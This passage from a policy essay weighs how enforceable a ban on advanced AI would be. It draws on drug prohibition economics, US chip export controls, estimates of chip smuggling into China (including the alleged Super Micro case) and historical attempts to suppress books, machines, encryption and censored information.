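The economist Tom Hwang, writing about US export controls on AI chips, argues that the wider the price gap a barrier creates between home and abroad, the more people can gain by getting round it. On this view, better enforcement can't remove the incentive, because the barrier creates it. In January 2026 the US government opened a limited legal route for selling some advanced chips to China, with a quantity cap and a proposed 25 per cent surcharge. Hwang approves of replacing a flat ban with a price, but says a 25 per cent surcharge barely reduces the incentive to smuggle when buyers will pay several hundred per cent extra.

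The cap probably matters more than the surcharge. Suppose a chip costs 100 in the United States and 400 on the Chinese black market. If Chinese firms could legally buy as many as they wanted at 125, nobody would pay 400, and a smuggler could gain at most 25 a chip. With a cap, the firms that miss out keep bidding for smuggled chips. A bigger surcharge on legal chips would give the US government a larger share of the profit on legal sales, but it would not discourage those firms.

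The average premium that Chinese firms pay for computing power is also much smaller than Hwang's figure might suggest. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs them about 60 per cent more than it would without the controls. Both figures can be right, because Hwang's is what buyers will pay for restricted chips, while the 60 per cent applies to all the computing power that Chinese firms use.

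### Firms and states as buyers

Most buyers of banned AI chips would be companies and governments, and governments don't always choose the best price. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that by 22 April 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China, although new US rules allowed it to. The Chinese government had blocked imports and told firms not to buy the chip unless necessary, as part of an effort to rely less on American hardware. A drug user has no comparable reason to turn down a legal supply.

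A government that trains a banned model on its own soil controls the local police, so p in the formula for illegal prices is close to zero unless other countries find a way to punish it. Companies are easier to punish than drug dealers, who often can't pay a large fine. But other producers may replace the companies that obey. Becker and colleagues note that most legal alcohol producers left the business under Prohibition, and that firms better at evading or bribing the police took their place. A secret successor to OpenAI or Google would need those skills as well as chips and researchers.

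Companies that use AI seem to respond to price more than drug users do. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the short-run elasticity of demand for AI models at just above one. At that elasticity, a price rise of 75 per cent would cut use by a little over 40 per cent and slightly reduce sellers' revenue, so a ban would not enrich sellers as drug prohibition enriches traffickers. The estimate is preliminary and concerns legal models that businesses use for everyday work. But a company or state that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might pay almost any price for it.

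AI models also lose their market much faster than drugs do. Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, and found that a leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96 per cent in a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. An effective ban on new models would stop this turnover and let companies earn money from old models for longer. It would also increase the reward for cheating, because the first company to release something better would have no competitors. But to profit, that company would have to sell the model openly or find a way to make money from it in secret.

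### Inputs and steady supply

Heroin is used up when someone takes it, so the buyer must soon return to the market, which gives the police another chance to intervene. A chip used to build AI can work for years, so a smuggler has to succeed only once to supply computing power for that long. This makes chips harder to control than drugs.

Large projects, though, need many chips and a continuous supply of them, because developers run many experiments before they settle on a design. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) compares the work to chemistry, where researchers try many mixtures and discard most of them. A project that receives its chips in unpredictable batches can't plan its experiments.

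Drug markets keep working well despite unreliable supply. Reuter reports that buyers usually have several suppliers, and that perhaps half of all heroin retailers are arrested in a given year. In one suburban area of Sydney, the market continued even though the price of a gram of heroin ranged from $118 to $11,667 over two years.

An AI project could be much more fragile. Suppose it needs ten shipments of chips, and the authorities have a 20 per cent chance of intercepting each one. If a single interception exposes the whole project, it has only about an 11 per cent chance of receiving all ten unnoticed. With the resulting 89 per cent risk and the other numbers unchanged, the price formula gives about 2,600 instead of 175. Smugglers would try to prevent this by using middlemen who don't know the final buyer, so that each shipment would be a separate risk, as it is for a drug dealer. The enforcers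 therefore have an advantage only if they can trace an intercepted chip to the project that ordered it.

### How enforcement moves production elsewhere

Banned markets also survive through displacement, in which enforcement moves an activity to another place, supplier or product. Caulkins and Reuter observe that when a government suppresses drug crops in one country, farmers and criminals in other lawless regions make up the lost supply.

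Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, seems to be another example. China banned most production and export of fentanyl-type drugs in May 2019. According to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*, seizures of fentanyl shipped directly from China fell from over 116 kilograms in 2017 to less than 200 grams in 2019. Fentanyl still spread throughout the North American market after 2019, and Mexican traffickers became important suppliers. Seizures are an imperfect measure of shipments, and the drop may have begun before the ban. But if direct shipments did fall, other routes more than replaced them.

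Users can also switch drugs. After the United Kingdom banned a range of new stimulants, users appear to have gone back to cocaine, and cocaine was detected in many more deaths, according to *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*. German users also returned to older drugs after a similar law. But cocaine production was rising worldwide in the same years, so the British ban may not have caused all of the change.

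Drugs have to be physically delivered to their users, but a company can use AI chips in another country over the internet, as Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* points out. A ban that left one country out could therefore send much of AI development there.

Chip production is much harder to move than coca growing. Farmers can plant coca on new land far more quickly than a country can build an advanced chip industry. Eye on China reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10 per cent in 2020 to 41 per cent in 2025. That is a share of a market that the export controls have kept small, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean production is moving quickly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the share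 could be around 1 per cent if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

### The iron law of prohibition

Critics of drug laws often argue that bans make drugs stronger. Richard Cowan named this the "iron law of prohibition" in a 1986 essay: "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become".

The idea generalises from Prohibition, when smugglers favoured spirits over bulky beer. Suppose smuggling a litre of any drink costs 10. That adds 200 to the cost of each litre of pure alcohol in beer with 5 per cent alcohol, but only 25 in whiskey with 40 per cent. According to an author at the Cato Institute, spirits and fortified wines rose from 40 per cent of alcohol consumption to almost 90 per cent under Prohibition, and drinkers quickly returned to beer and weaker wine after repeal.

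Other drugs fit the pattern less well. Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) describes a 2017 paper by Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis that uses the iron law to explain the shift from prescription painkillers to heroin and then fentanyl. The drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins told Undark the law was "bogus". Many fentanyl pills entering the United States weigh 120 milligrams but contain only about 2 milligrams of fentanyl, and traffickers who badly needed to save space would press the pills after crossing the border. Fentanyl also appeals to traffickers because it is cheap to make and requires no poppy fields.

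Legal drugs have also become stronger. Caulkins and Humphreys (2023) report that the average potency of seized cannabis never exceeded 5 per cent before 2000, whereas flower sold in licensed shops averaged more than 20 per cent within a few years of legalisation. Bans give smugglers a reason to prefer compact products, and the effect seems to have been large for alcohol. But producers have other reasons to raise potency, so an increase under a ban doesn't show that the ban caused it.

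### Did chip limits make AI more efficient?

In AI, the equivalent of whiskey would be a model that gets more ability out of fewer chips. If the iron law applies, restricting chips should push developers towards such models. The usual example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules, and presents efficient models as a Chinese adjustment to the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting around hardware limits instead of being held back by them.

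RAND rejects the idea that the controls backfired. The computing power needed for a given level of AI performance had already been halving about every eight months for twelve years, and American companies were making their models more efficient too. The H800 performed as well as the restricted H100, and DeepSeek had acquired 10,000 older Nvidia chips before the controls began, so V3 is weak evidence of how developers respond to severe scarcity. RAND adds that if a shortage of computing power improved innovation, poor start-ups would be leading the field.

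DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is a later test. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with an input of a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), the larger version of V4 needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that V3.2 needs, and 10 per cent of one type of memory. These large savings apply to running the model on very long inputs, not to training it. V4's developers put it three to six months behind the leading models, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* argues that the gap is wider. Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here* reports that DeepSeek had to limit access to the larger version at launch because it was short of advanced chips.

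DeepSeek may have had reasons to economise besides the chip controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites weaker Chinese chips and a lack of capital. Any company with less money than its rivals has a reason to economise, with or without a ban.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes, on what it calls limited evidence, that laboratories with a tenth of their rivals' computing power probably can't make up the difference through efficiency. It finds no sign that they invent better methods faster, partly because testing a new method takes a lot of computing power. They can copy published ideas, but so can their rivals. Their best option is to train on the output of a leading model, which may cut the computing power they need several times over.

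Chip limits have probably turned Chinese developers' attention towards efficiency, but there is little evidence that they have sped up progress in efficiency overall. Under a ban, however, an illegal project would only have to reach the level of ability that the law was meant to prevent, rather than match the best model in the world, and efficiency gains make any fixed level easier to reach.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements in training methods used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. About half would still have been possible if each developer had been limited to eight H100s, roughly the ceiling that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest for unmonitored chips. Barnett counted only the computing power behind published results, so failed experiments could make the true requirement higher. But developers with fewer chips would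 probably use them more carefully, and might concentrate on methods suited to small machines, as the iron law would predict.

Barnett, who thinks safer development is probably worth some loss of speed, concludes that limits on computing power must be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions. At the recent rate of progress, the computing power needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, unless the ban also slowed the research.

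## What does the smuggling of AI chips show?

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. These controls are the closest existing test of how well a ban on AI hardware could be enforced, because an AI ban would have to control the same chips, and Chinese companies want them badly and can pay for them. Despite the controls, smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of these chips into China.

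### How the rules changed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, introduced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It required licences for chips above set performance levels, then tightened and widened the rules in October 2023. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' branches abroad, which the bureau had to repeat in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

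Nvidia kept designing weaker chips that met the limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of one of them, the H20. In April 2025 the US government halted H20 exports too, but it reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

The limited legal route that Hwang discusses came next and covered a much stronger chip, the H200. President Trump announced it on 8 December 2025, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously refused licences to export these chips to China by default, but now they would judge each application separately. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold for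 use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

In July 2026 the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so American reluctance was not the only reason. In August China admitted its first H200s under its own import licences. The buyers had to keep most of their American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November Nvidia had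 stopped shipping the licensed chips again, after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

A rule of 19 November 2026 dealt with two ways round the controls. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad, generally legally. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, a threshold of about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on, but it exempts many US-owned customers.

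### One route into China

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged two employees of Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds AI servers, and a broker. A server is the machine that holds the chips in a data centre. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme, which worked roughly like this:

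1. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers from Super Micro and signed false documents saying that it would use them itself.
2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to the buyer.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
4. The conspirators filled a rented warehouse with thousands of "dummy" servers, which did not work, to show to inspectors.

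The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Surveillance cameras later filmed two men preparing for a Commerce Department visit. They used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers so that dummy servers would match the missing machines. They had already displayed some of the dummies for an audit by Super Micro.

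On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department announced a new version of the indictment, which adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly used several companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and for customers in China. Prosecutors say that one of Shao's companies makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, and that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) also names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, Super Micro's Taiwan manager. Liaw is awaiting trial, while Shao and Chang are fugitives. No court has yet tested the allegations.

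### Estimating the total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

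Epoch reached this figure by counting the chips in two ways. The first counts chips when they are diverted from the legal trade. Indictments and news investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, with computing power equal to 282,000 H100s. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power.

Epoch then adjusts for allegations that may be wrong and for undetected smuggling. A simplified version of the calculation counts three-quarters of the Super Micro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips, the midpoints of Epoch's ranges for the two big cases. Adding all the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that about 80 per cent of what the reports allege is accurate, which leaves roughly 150,000. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. Epoch's simulation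 repeats a more detailed calculation many times with randomly drawn values, and its median result is 530,000.

The December indictment may change this count. Epoch treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases because reports suggested that Megaspeed bought its chips elsewhere. Prosecutors now allege that the Super Micro defendants diverted servers on Megaspeed's behalf, so Epoch may have counted some chips twice. But Epoch also allowed that none of Megaspeed's missing chips may have reached China, and the new allegations make that less likely.

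The second count starts from resale inside China, where reporters have found sellers fairly easily. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, which it puts at about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. This count has a median of 700,000 and an even wider range, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

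Epoch averages the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two counts have different errors. But both depend heavily on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find.

Two earlier estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated smuggling in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the figures to 2025. Epoch compares their central estimates with its own:

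| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(The yearly figures do not add up exactly to the totals, because the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians.)

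The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips, because Epoch thinks smugglers moved newer chips. It assumes that a large share of those smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s, from the generation after the H100. The broad agreement is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. A mistake in the CNAS assumptions about dealers would affect all three estimates.

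### Detection and interception

Epoch's estimate of the number of diverted chips depends most on its assumption that a quarter of smuggling is detected. In the simplified calculation, a detection rate of 10 per cent would give a total of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, while a rate of 80 per cent would give 190,000. Epoch considers this whole range plausible, though a note in the same report gives 60 per cent as the upper end, and it says the evidence is not enough to determine the rate.

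It took its central figure from research on financial crime, which suggests that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. Epoch expects a higher rate for chips than for some other smuggled goods, such as drugs, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. Megaspeed, for example, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in the company's data centres, so reporters could work out that about 50,000 were missing without seeing any cross a border. Past heroin sales are harder to trace because street dealers leave no comparable purchase orders and their customers soon consume the drug.

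But detection often comes too late to stop the chips. The Super Micro defendants were charged about ten months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left for China. The Chinese government does not want to enforce the same rules, so the United States can punish the smugglers within its reach but can't recover the hardware. If China did want to enforce them, late detection would still be useful, because investigators could follow the records to machines that were still running.

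Prices give some idea of how many shipments the authorities intercept. Epoch suggests that smuggled chips sell for 50 to 100 per cent more than the manufacturer's price. One broker's chips, worth about $180 million at the manufacturer's price, sold for $230 million, a premium of 28 per cent, while another's sold for about double the manufacturer's price. These premiums are far below the several hundred per cent that Hwang says buyers will pay.

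Under the formula for illegal prices, a seller who pays 100 for a chip and charges 150 can lose at most one chip in three before losing money, even with no other costs and no fear of prison. Since smugglers also pay middlemen and forge documents, the actual share of chips intercepted is probably much lower. A 50 per cent premium on $2.5 billion of servers would bring in $1.25 billion to cover the smugglers' costs and profit.

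### Do the controls work?

The smuggling figures support the view that the controls let many chips through. If Epoch's central estimate is right, China got a third of its AI computing power illegally, and the top of the range is more than half. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China in the months after the H20 restriction of April 2025. It also found that the chip dealers offered most widely was the B200, a recent model that the United States had never allowed China to buy.

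Yet the same estimate implies that China remained far behind. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's, China had only about 9 per cent of the world's total, including smuggled chips. DeepSeek's shortage of chips when it released V4 and the premium Chinese firms pay for computing power also suggest that China was behind.

Calculating the leakage requires knowing how many chips China would have bought without the controls. Epoch's figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents, of which China had about 2 million, including 1.3 million from legal imports and its own factories. If China would otherwise have held a fifth of the world's computing power, or 4.4 million, the controls would have had to block 3.1 million. The 660,000 that got through would then be leakage of about 21 per cent. If China would have held only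 a tenth, leakage would be about 75 per cent. China's wealth and its large technology companies make the first case more plausible, but neither share is estimated from data.

China's government also caused part of the shortfall by turning away H20s and H200s that the United States was willing to sell. The shortfall in chips overstates the shortage of computing power, because Epoch's figures leave out the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rented. A company that can legally rent B200s in Malaysia has less need to smuggle them, so the November 2026 rule could increase smuggling even as it closes a gap in the controls.

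Legal sales seem to reduce demand for smuggled chips. When the United States allowed H20 exports again in July 2025, that demand appeared to fall at first, though Epoch is unsure whether it recovered once China blocked the imports.

### Differences from a ban on AI

Selling chips restricted by American export law is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise openly and buyers need not fear the police. A worldwide ban that China joined and enforced would force dealers to hide, which would raise their costs and probably reduce sales. It would also make the trade harder to measure, since reporters could no longer count the shops selling chips.

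The controls also apply only to some buyers. Most companies outside China can lawfully own advanced chips, and the Super Micro scheme depended on one of them acting as the official customer. That cover would be less useful if governments tracked every large stock of chips worldwide. But a ban on everyone would give companies outside China a reason to smuggle too, including American companies that can now buy as many chips as they can afford.

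The rules also do not forbid China from developing advanced AI. A Chinese company can train any model on the chips it has and publish the results. The smuggling is therefore evidence of how well governments can restrict the supply of hardware, but it is almost no evidence of whether they could find a secret training project. American policy on hardware was also inconsistent. Within a year the government banned sales of the H20, allowed them again and then approved sales of the far more powerful H200, so a firmer policy might have worked better.

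Enforcers of a ban on superintelligence would also have to consider how many chips one project could gather. The smuggled chips had about as much computing power in total as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025, but they went to many buyers. Dealers described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one mentioned an order for 2,000. The alleged Super Micro scheme moved tens of thousands, although prosecutors refer to several customers in China. A few schemes of that size would do more to undermine a ban on large training projects than a hundred small shops would.

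## Can governments suppress knowledge?

Smugglers have to carry every AI chip across a border and no longer have it once they sell it, whereas someone who passes on a formula or a computer file still has it. Over the centuries, governments have tried to suppress books, machine designs, weapon secrets and software. They seldom destroyed the information, but they sometimes delayed its use or kept it from most people.

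### Why information is hard to contain

Economists call ideas "nonrivalrous" because one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. This is why better technology can raise output across a whole economy in growth models such as the one in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Nonrivalry also makes partial enforcement far less useful. If customs officers seize nine of every ten smuggled chips, buyers get a tenth as many, but if they seize nine of every ten copies of a file, anyone with a surviving copy can replace the rest in minutes.

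A secret also gets out if even one person who knows it talks. Suppose 50 people know a secret, and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. With ten people, the risk is 18 per cent in a year but 87 per cent over ten years. Small groups can therefore keep a secret for a while, but even they will probably leak it eventually.

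Leaked knowledge helps only people who find it, see its value and have the means to use it. Much of the historical evidence is about how often people lack one of these.

### Forbidden books and machines

The Catholic Church maintained its Index of Forbidden Books from the mid-16th century until 1966. The Index listed thousands of titles that Catholics could not print or read without permission. Catholic rulers could enforce it as law, but much depended on whether they wanted to. Venice was one of Europe's main printing centres, and its printers faced minimal censorship until 1547. Comino, Galasso and Graziano's *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* links the change to a shift in the European balance of power that altered the republic's relationship with the Pope.

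Books banned by the Catholic Church circulated secretly or were printed beyond the censors' reach, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*. After the Inquisition banned Galileo's *Dialogue* in 1633, a Latin translation appeared in Protestant Strasbourg within two years, and a Dutch printer published his next book. The CAGE Research Centre (2022) reports that censorship also encouraged creative people to move to places that resisted it.

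But many people obeyed the Church where it had power. In 1620 it told owners of Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth to correct certain passages by hand. The historian Owen Gingerich tracked down hundreds of surviving copies and found the corrections in most of those that had been in Italy at the time and in very few of the others. The Index changed what Italians could read, but it didn't stop astronomy in the rest of Europe.

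Britain tried to keep its industrial skills at home. By the 1780s Parliament had made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, or to export textile machines, tools and plans. Artisans who emigrated risked losing their property and their rights as British subjects. Samuel Slater, the best-known evader of these laws, had trained in an English cotton mill and sailed for the United States in 1789, reportedly dressed as a farm worker and carrying no drawings. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought spinning machines that Americans had built from second-hand knowledge of British designs, but the machines worked badly. By the end of 1790 Slater had water-powered machines running for Brown.

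Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843, by which time mechanized spinning was well established in America and on the Continent. But Americans first ran a water-powered spinning frame successfully about 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented it in 1769. The bans don't account for all of that delay, since the United States was at war for part of the period and had little capital and few mechanics. Still, they may have kept the technology in Britain for some valuable years, even though they failed to keep it there permanently.

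### Secrets and software in American courts

In March 1979 a federal judge ordered *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, not to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to nuclear facilities. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produces it. The order held for about six months. Then a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information, written by Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied the bomb as a hobby. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article that November.

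Five countries had tested a hydrogen bomb by 1979, and only India and North Korea have since announced tests of their own. Even with a design published in a magazine, a builder needs plutonium or enriched uranium for the fission bomb that sets off the fusion.

Encryption software was harder to suppress, because users need only a copy of the program. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and nobody could export it without a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the matter in 1996. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters printed its source code (the program as programmers write it) and shipped it to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

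Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 for requiring him to get a licence before publishing it. A federal appeals court ruled for him in May 1999. The government relaxed its rules the following January, before a larger panel of judges could rehear the case.

The export limits did shape what most people used, because ordinary customers took whatever encryption came with their browser. To sell abroad, companies such as Netscape shipped browsers with deliberately weak encryption, which a well-equipped attacker could break in days. Many websites kept accepting this encryption long after the rules had changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit this. The people with the most reason to want strong encryption could get PGP.

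Film studios had a similar experience with DVDs. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on the discs. The studios sued the magazine *2600* under an American law against tools that defeat copy protection, and won an order forbidding it to post the program or link to it. By then thousands of people had copies, and protesters had printed the code on T-shirts. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen. The American law did keep respectable companies from selling such programs. In 2009 a judge stopped RealNetworks from selling one that copied DVDs, although free programs that did the same job were easy to find online.

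The US government has tried to suppress the files for 3D-printed guns, which guillermopower puts in the same class as AI models. In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for a single-shot plastic pistol, and within days the State Department demanded their removal under arms export rules. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times and put them on other sites. The department gave up its case in 2018, but several states went to court to keep the files offline, and years of litigation followed. Designers kept working in the meantime, and resistance fighters in Myanmar have since made and used a semi-automatic gun whose designer published the plans in 2020.

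The authorities did not get the information back in any of these cases. The consequences depended largely on what someone could do with only the information. Anyone with a computer could run DeCSS, but a hydrogen bomb design is useless without a nuclear industry. A gun file falls somewhere between the two.

### Censorship that works on most people

China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, but users can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad. In 2015 some VPNs and similar tools were free, and others cost up to $25 a month. But the political scientist Margaret Roberts reported that only about 3 to 5 per cent of urban residents used a VPN (*Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, 2017).

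Roberts explains this by comparing censorship to a tax. The Chinese government threatens prominent journalists, activists and academics with punishment, but it rarely punishes ordinary readers. Instead, it makes information slower or more expensive for them to reach. Government workers also add about 448 million distracting social media posts a year. In one survey, only half of urban internet users knew the Firewall existed. Among those who knew they could get around it but didn't, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother, and very few said they were afraid.

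Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when censorship becomes easy to bypass. They randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing to ordinary censored internet or 18 months of free access to tools that bypass the Firewall. (Stanford SCCEI's summary of the 2019 version, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, gives the number as 1,400.) The researchers could see which foreign sites the students with free access visited. Nearly half of them never used the tools, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

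Some students also received incentives to visit Western news sites for four months. They kept reading after the incentives stopped, spending on average 435 per cent more time on foreign news, and about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. They became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. Their roommates learned a little too. If a student had read about a censored event, the roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly.

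This lasting change suggests that the students had ignored foreign news because they underestimated its value, not because they feared punishment. Chen and Yang calculate that the censorship could survive even if many more students got free access. It probably could not survive if all of them got the encouragement too, because enough would then read and pass on the news to inform the whole student population. Yang told the American Economic Association in an interview that opponents of censorship "need to tell people where to look."

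People don't need to be told to look for a way around censorship when it blocks something they use every day. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Overnight, one VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. Many of the people who bypassed the Firewall to reach Instagram then joined Twitter or read blocked Wikipedia pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Roberts, who studied the episode with William Hobbs, believes that the block led to millions of VPN downloads. Crises have a similar effect. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) found that circumvention also surged during the pandemic.

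The Instagram block worked on nearly half of the app's users in China, who stopped posting, but it weakened the rest of the country's censorship system. A government that abruptly cut people off from the chatbots they rely on might see a similar reaction. A ban on superintelligence would not disrupt anyone's habits, because nobody has built it yet.

### Experts and tacit knowledge

The people who get past the Firewall tend to be young, well paid and well educated. A government that wants to keep the general public quiet may be able to tolerate that. It would be a poor result for a ban on dangerous technical knowledge, because the obstacles do least to stop the people best able to use it. If 10,000 people could use a forbidden method and a ban deterred 95 per cent of them, the remaining 500 could still staff a research laboratory. The limits on AI research in some draft treaties would face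 this problem, so the evidence about Beijing students gives little reason to expect those limits to work.

Experts, however, often need more than a document. Tacit knowledge is skill that people pick up through practice and can't fully write down. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that none had succeeded from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Brown's bad spinning machines and Slater's success without drawings both fit this pattern, so Parliament had good reason to worry about artisans as well as plans.

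Tacit knowledge can also disappear. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if designers stopped designing and testing weapons, their skills would fade as they retired, and nuclear weapons could become partly "uninvented". Cecile overlooks this possibility in saying that opponents of AI can't uninvent it. But the skill would have to fade everywhere, and a rival who kept a team together would be far ahead.

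There is also evidence that good scientists can do without much of this tacit knowledge. Between 1964 and 1967, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked young physicists with no weapons experience, at most three at a time, to design an atomic bomb using only unclassified information. Their design would probably have worked. But they did not have to build it, and much of the tacit knowledge in weapons work concerns handling and shaping the materials.

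Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, applies the same reasoning to AI. Hagendorff uses "forbidden knowledge" for findings that people consider too dangerous to produce or share, and ranks what a researcher can release by how easily others could use it:

1. a mere idea
2. a concept paper
3. pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps
4. a detailed paper
5. training data
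6. trained models
7. source code
8. a ready-made product

The less a researcher releases, the more skill an outsider needs to reproduce the result. Skilled people are scarce, so releasing less should reduce misuse. Even releasing only the idea carries some risk, because people with bad intentions may not have thought of it themselves.

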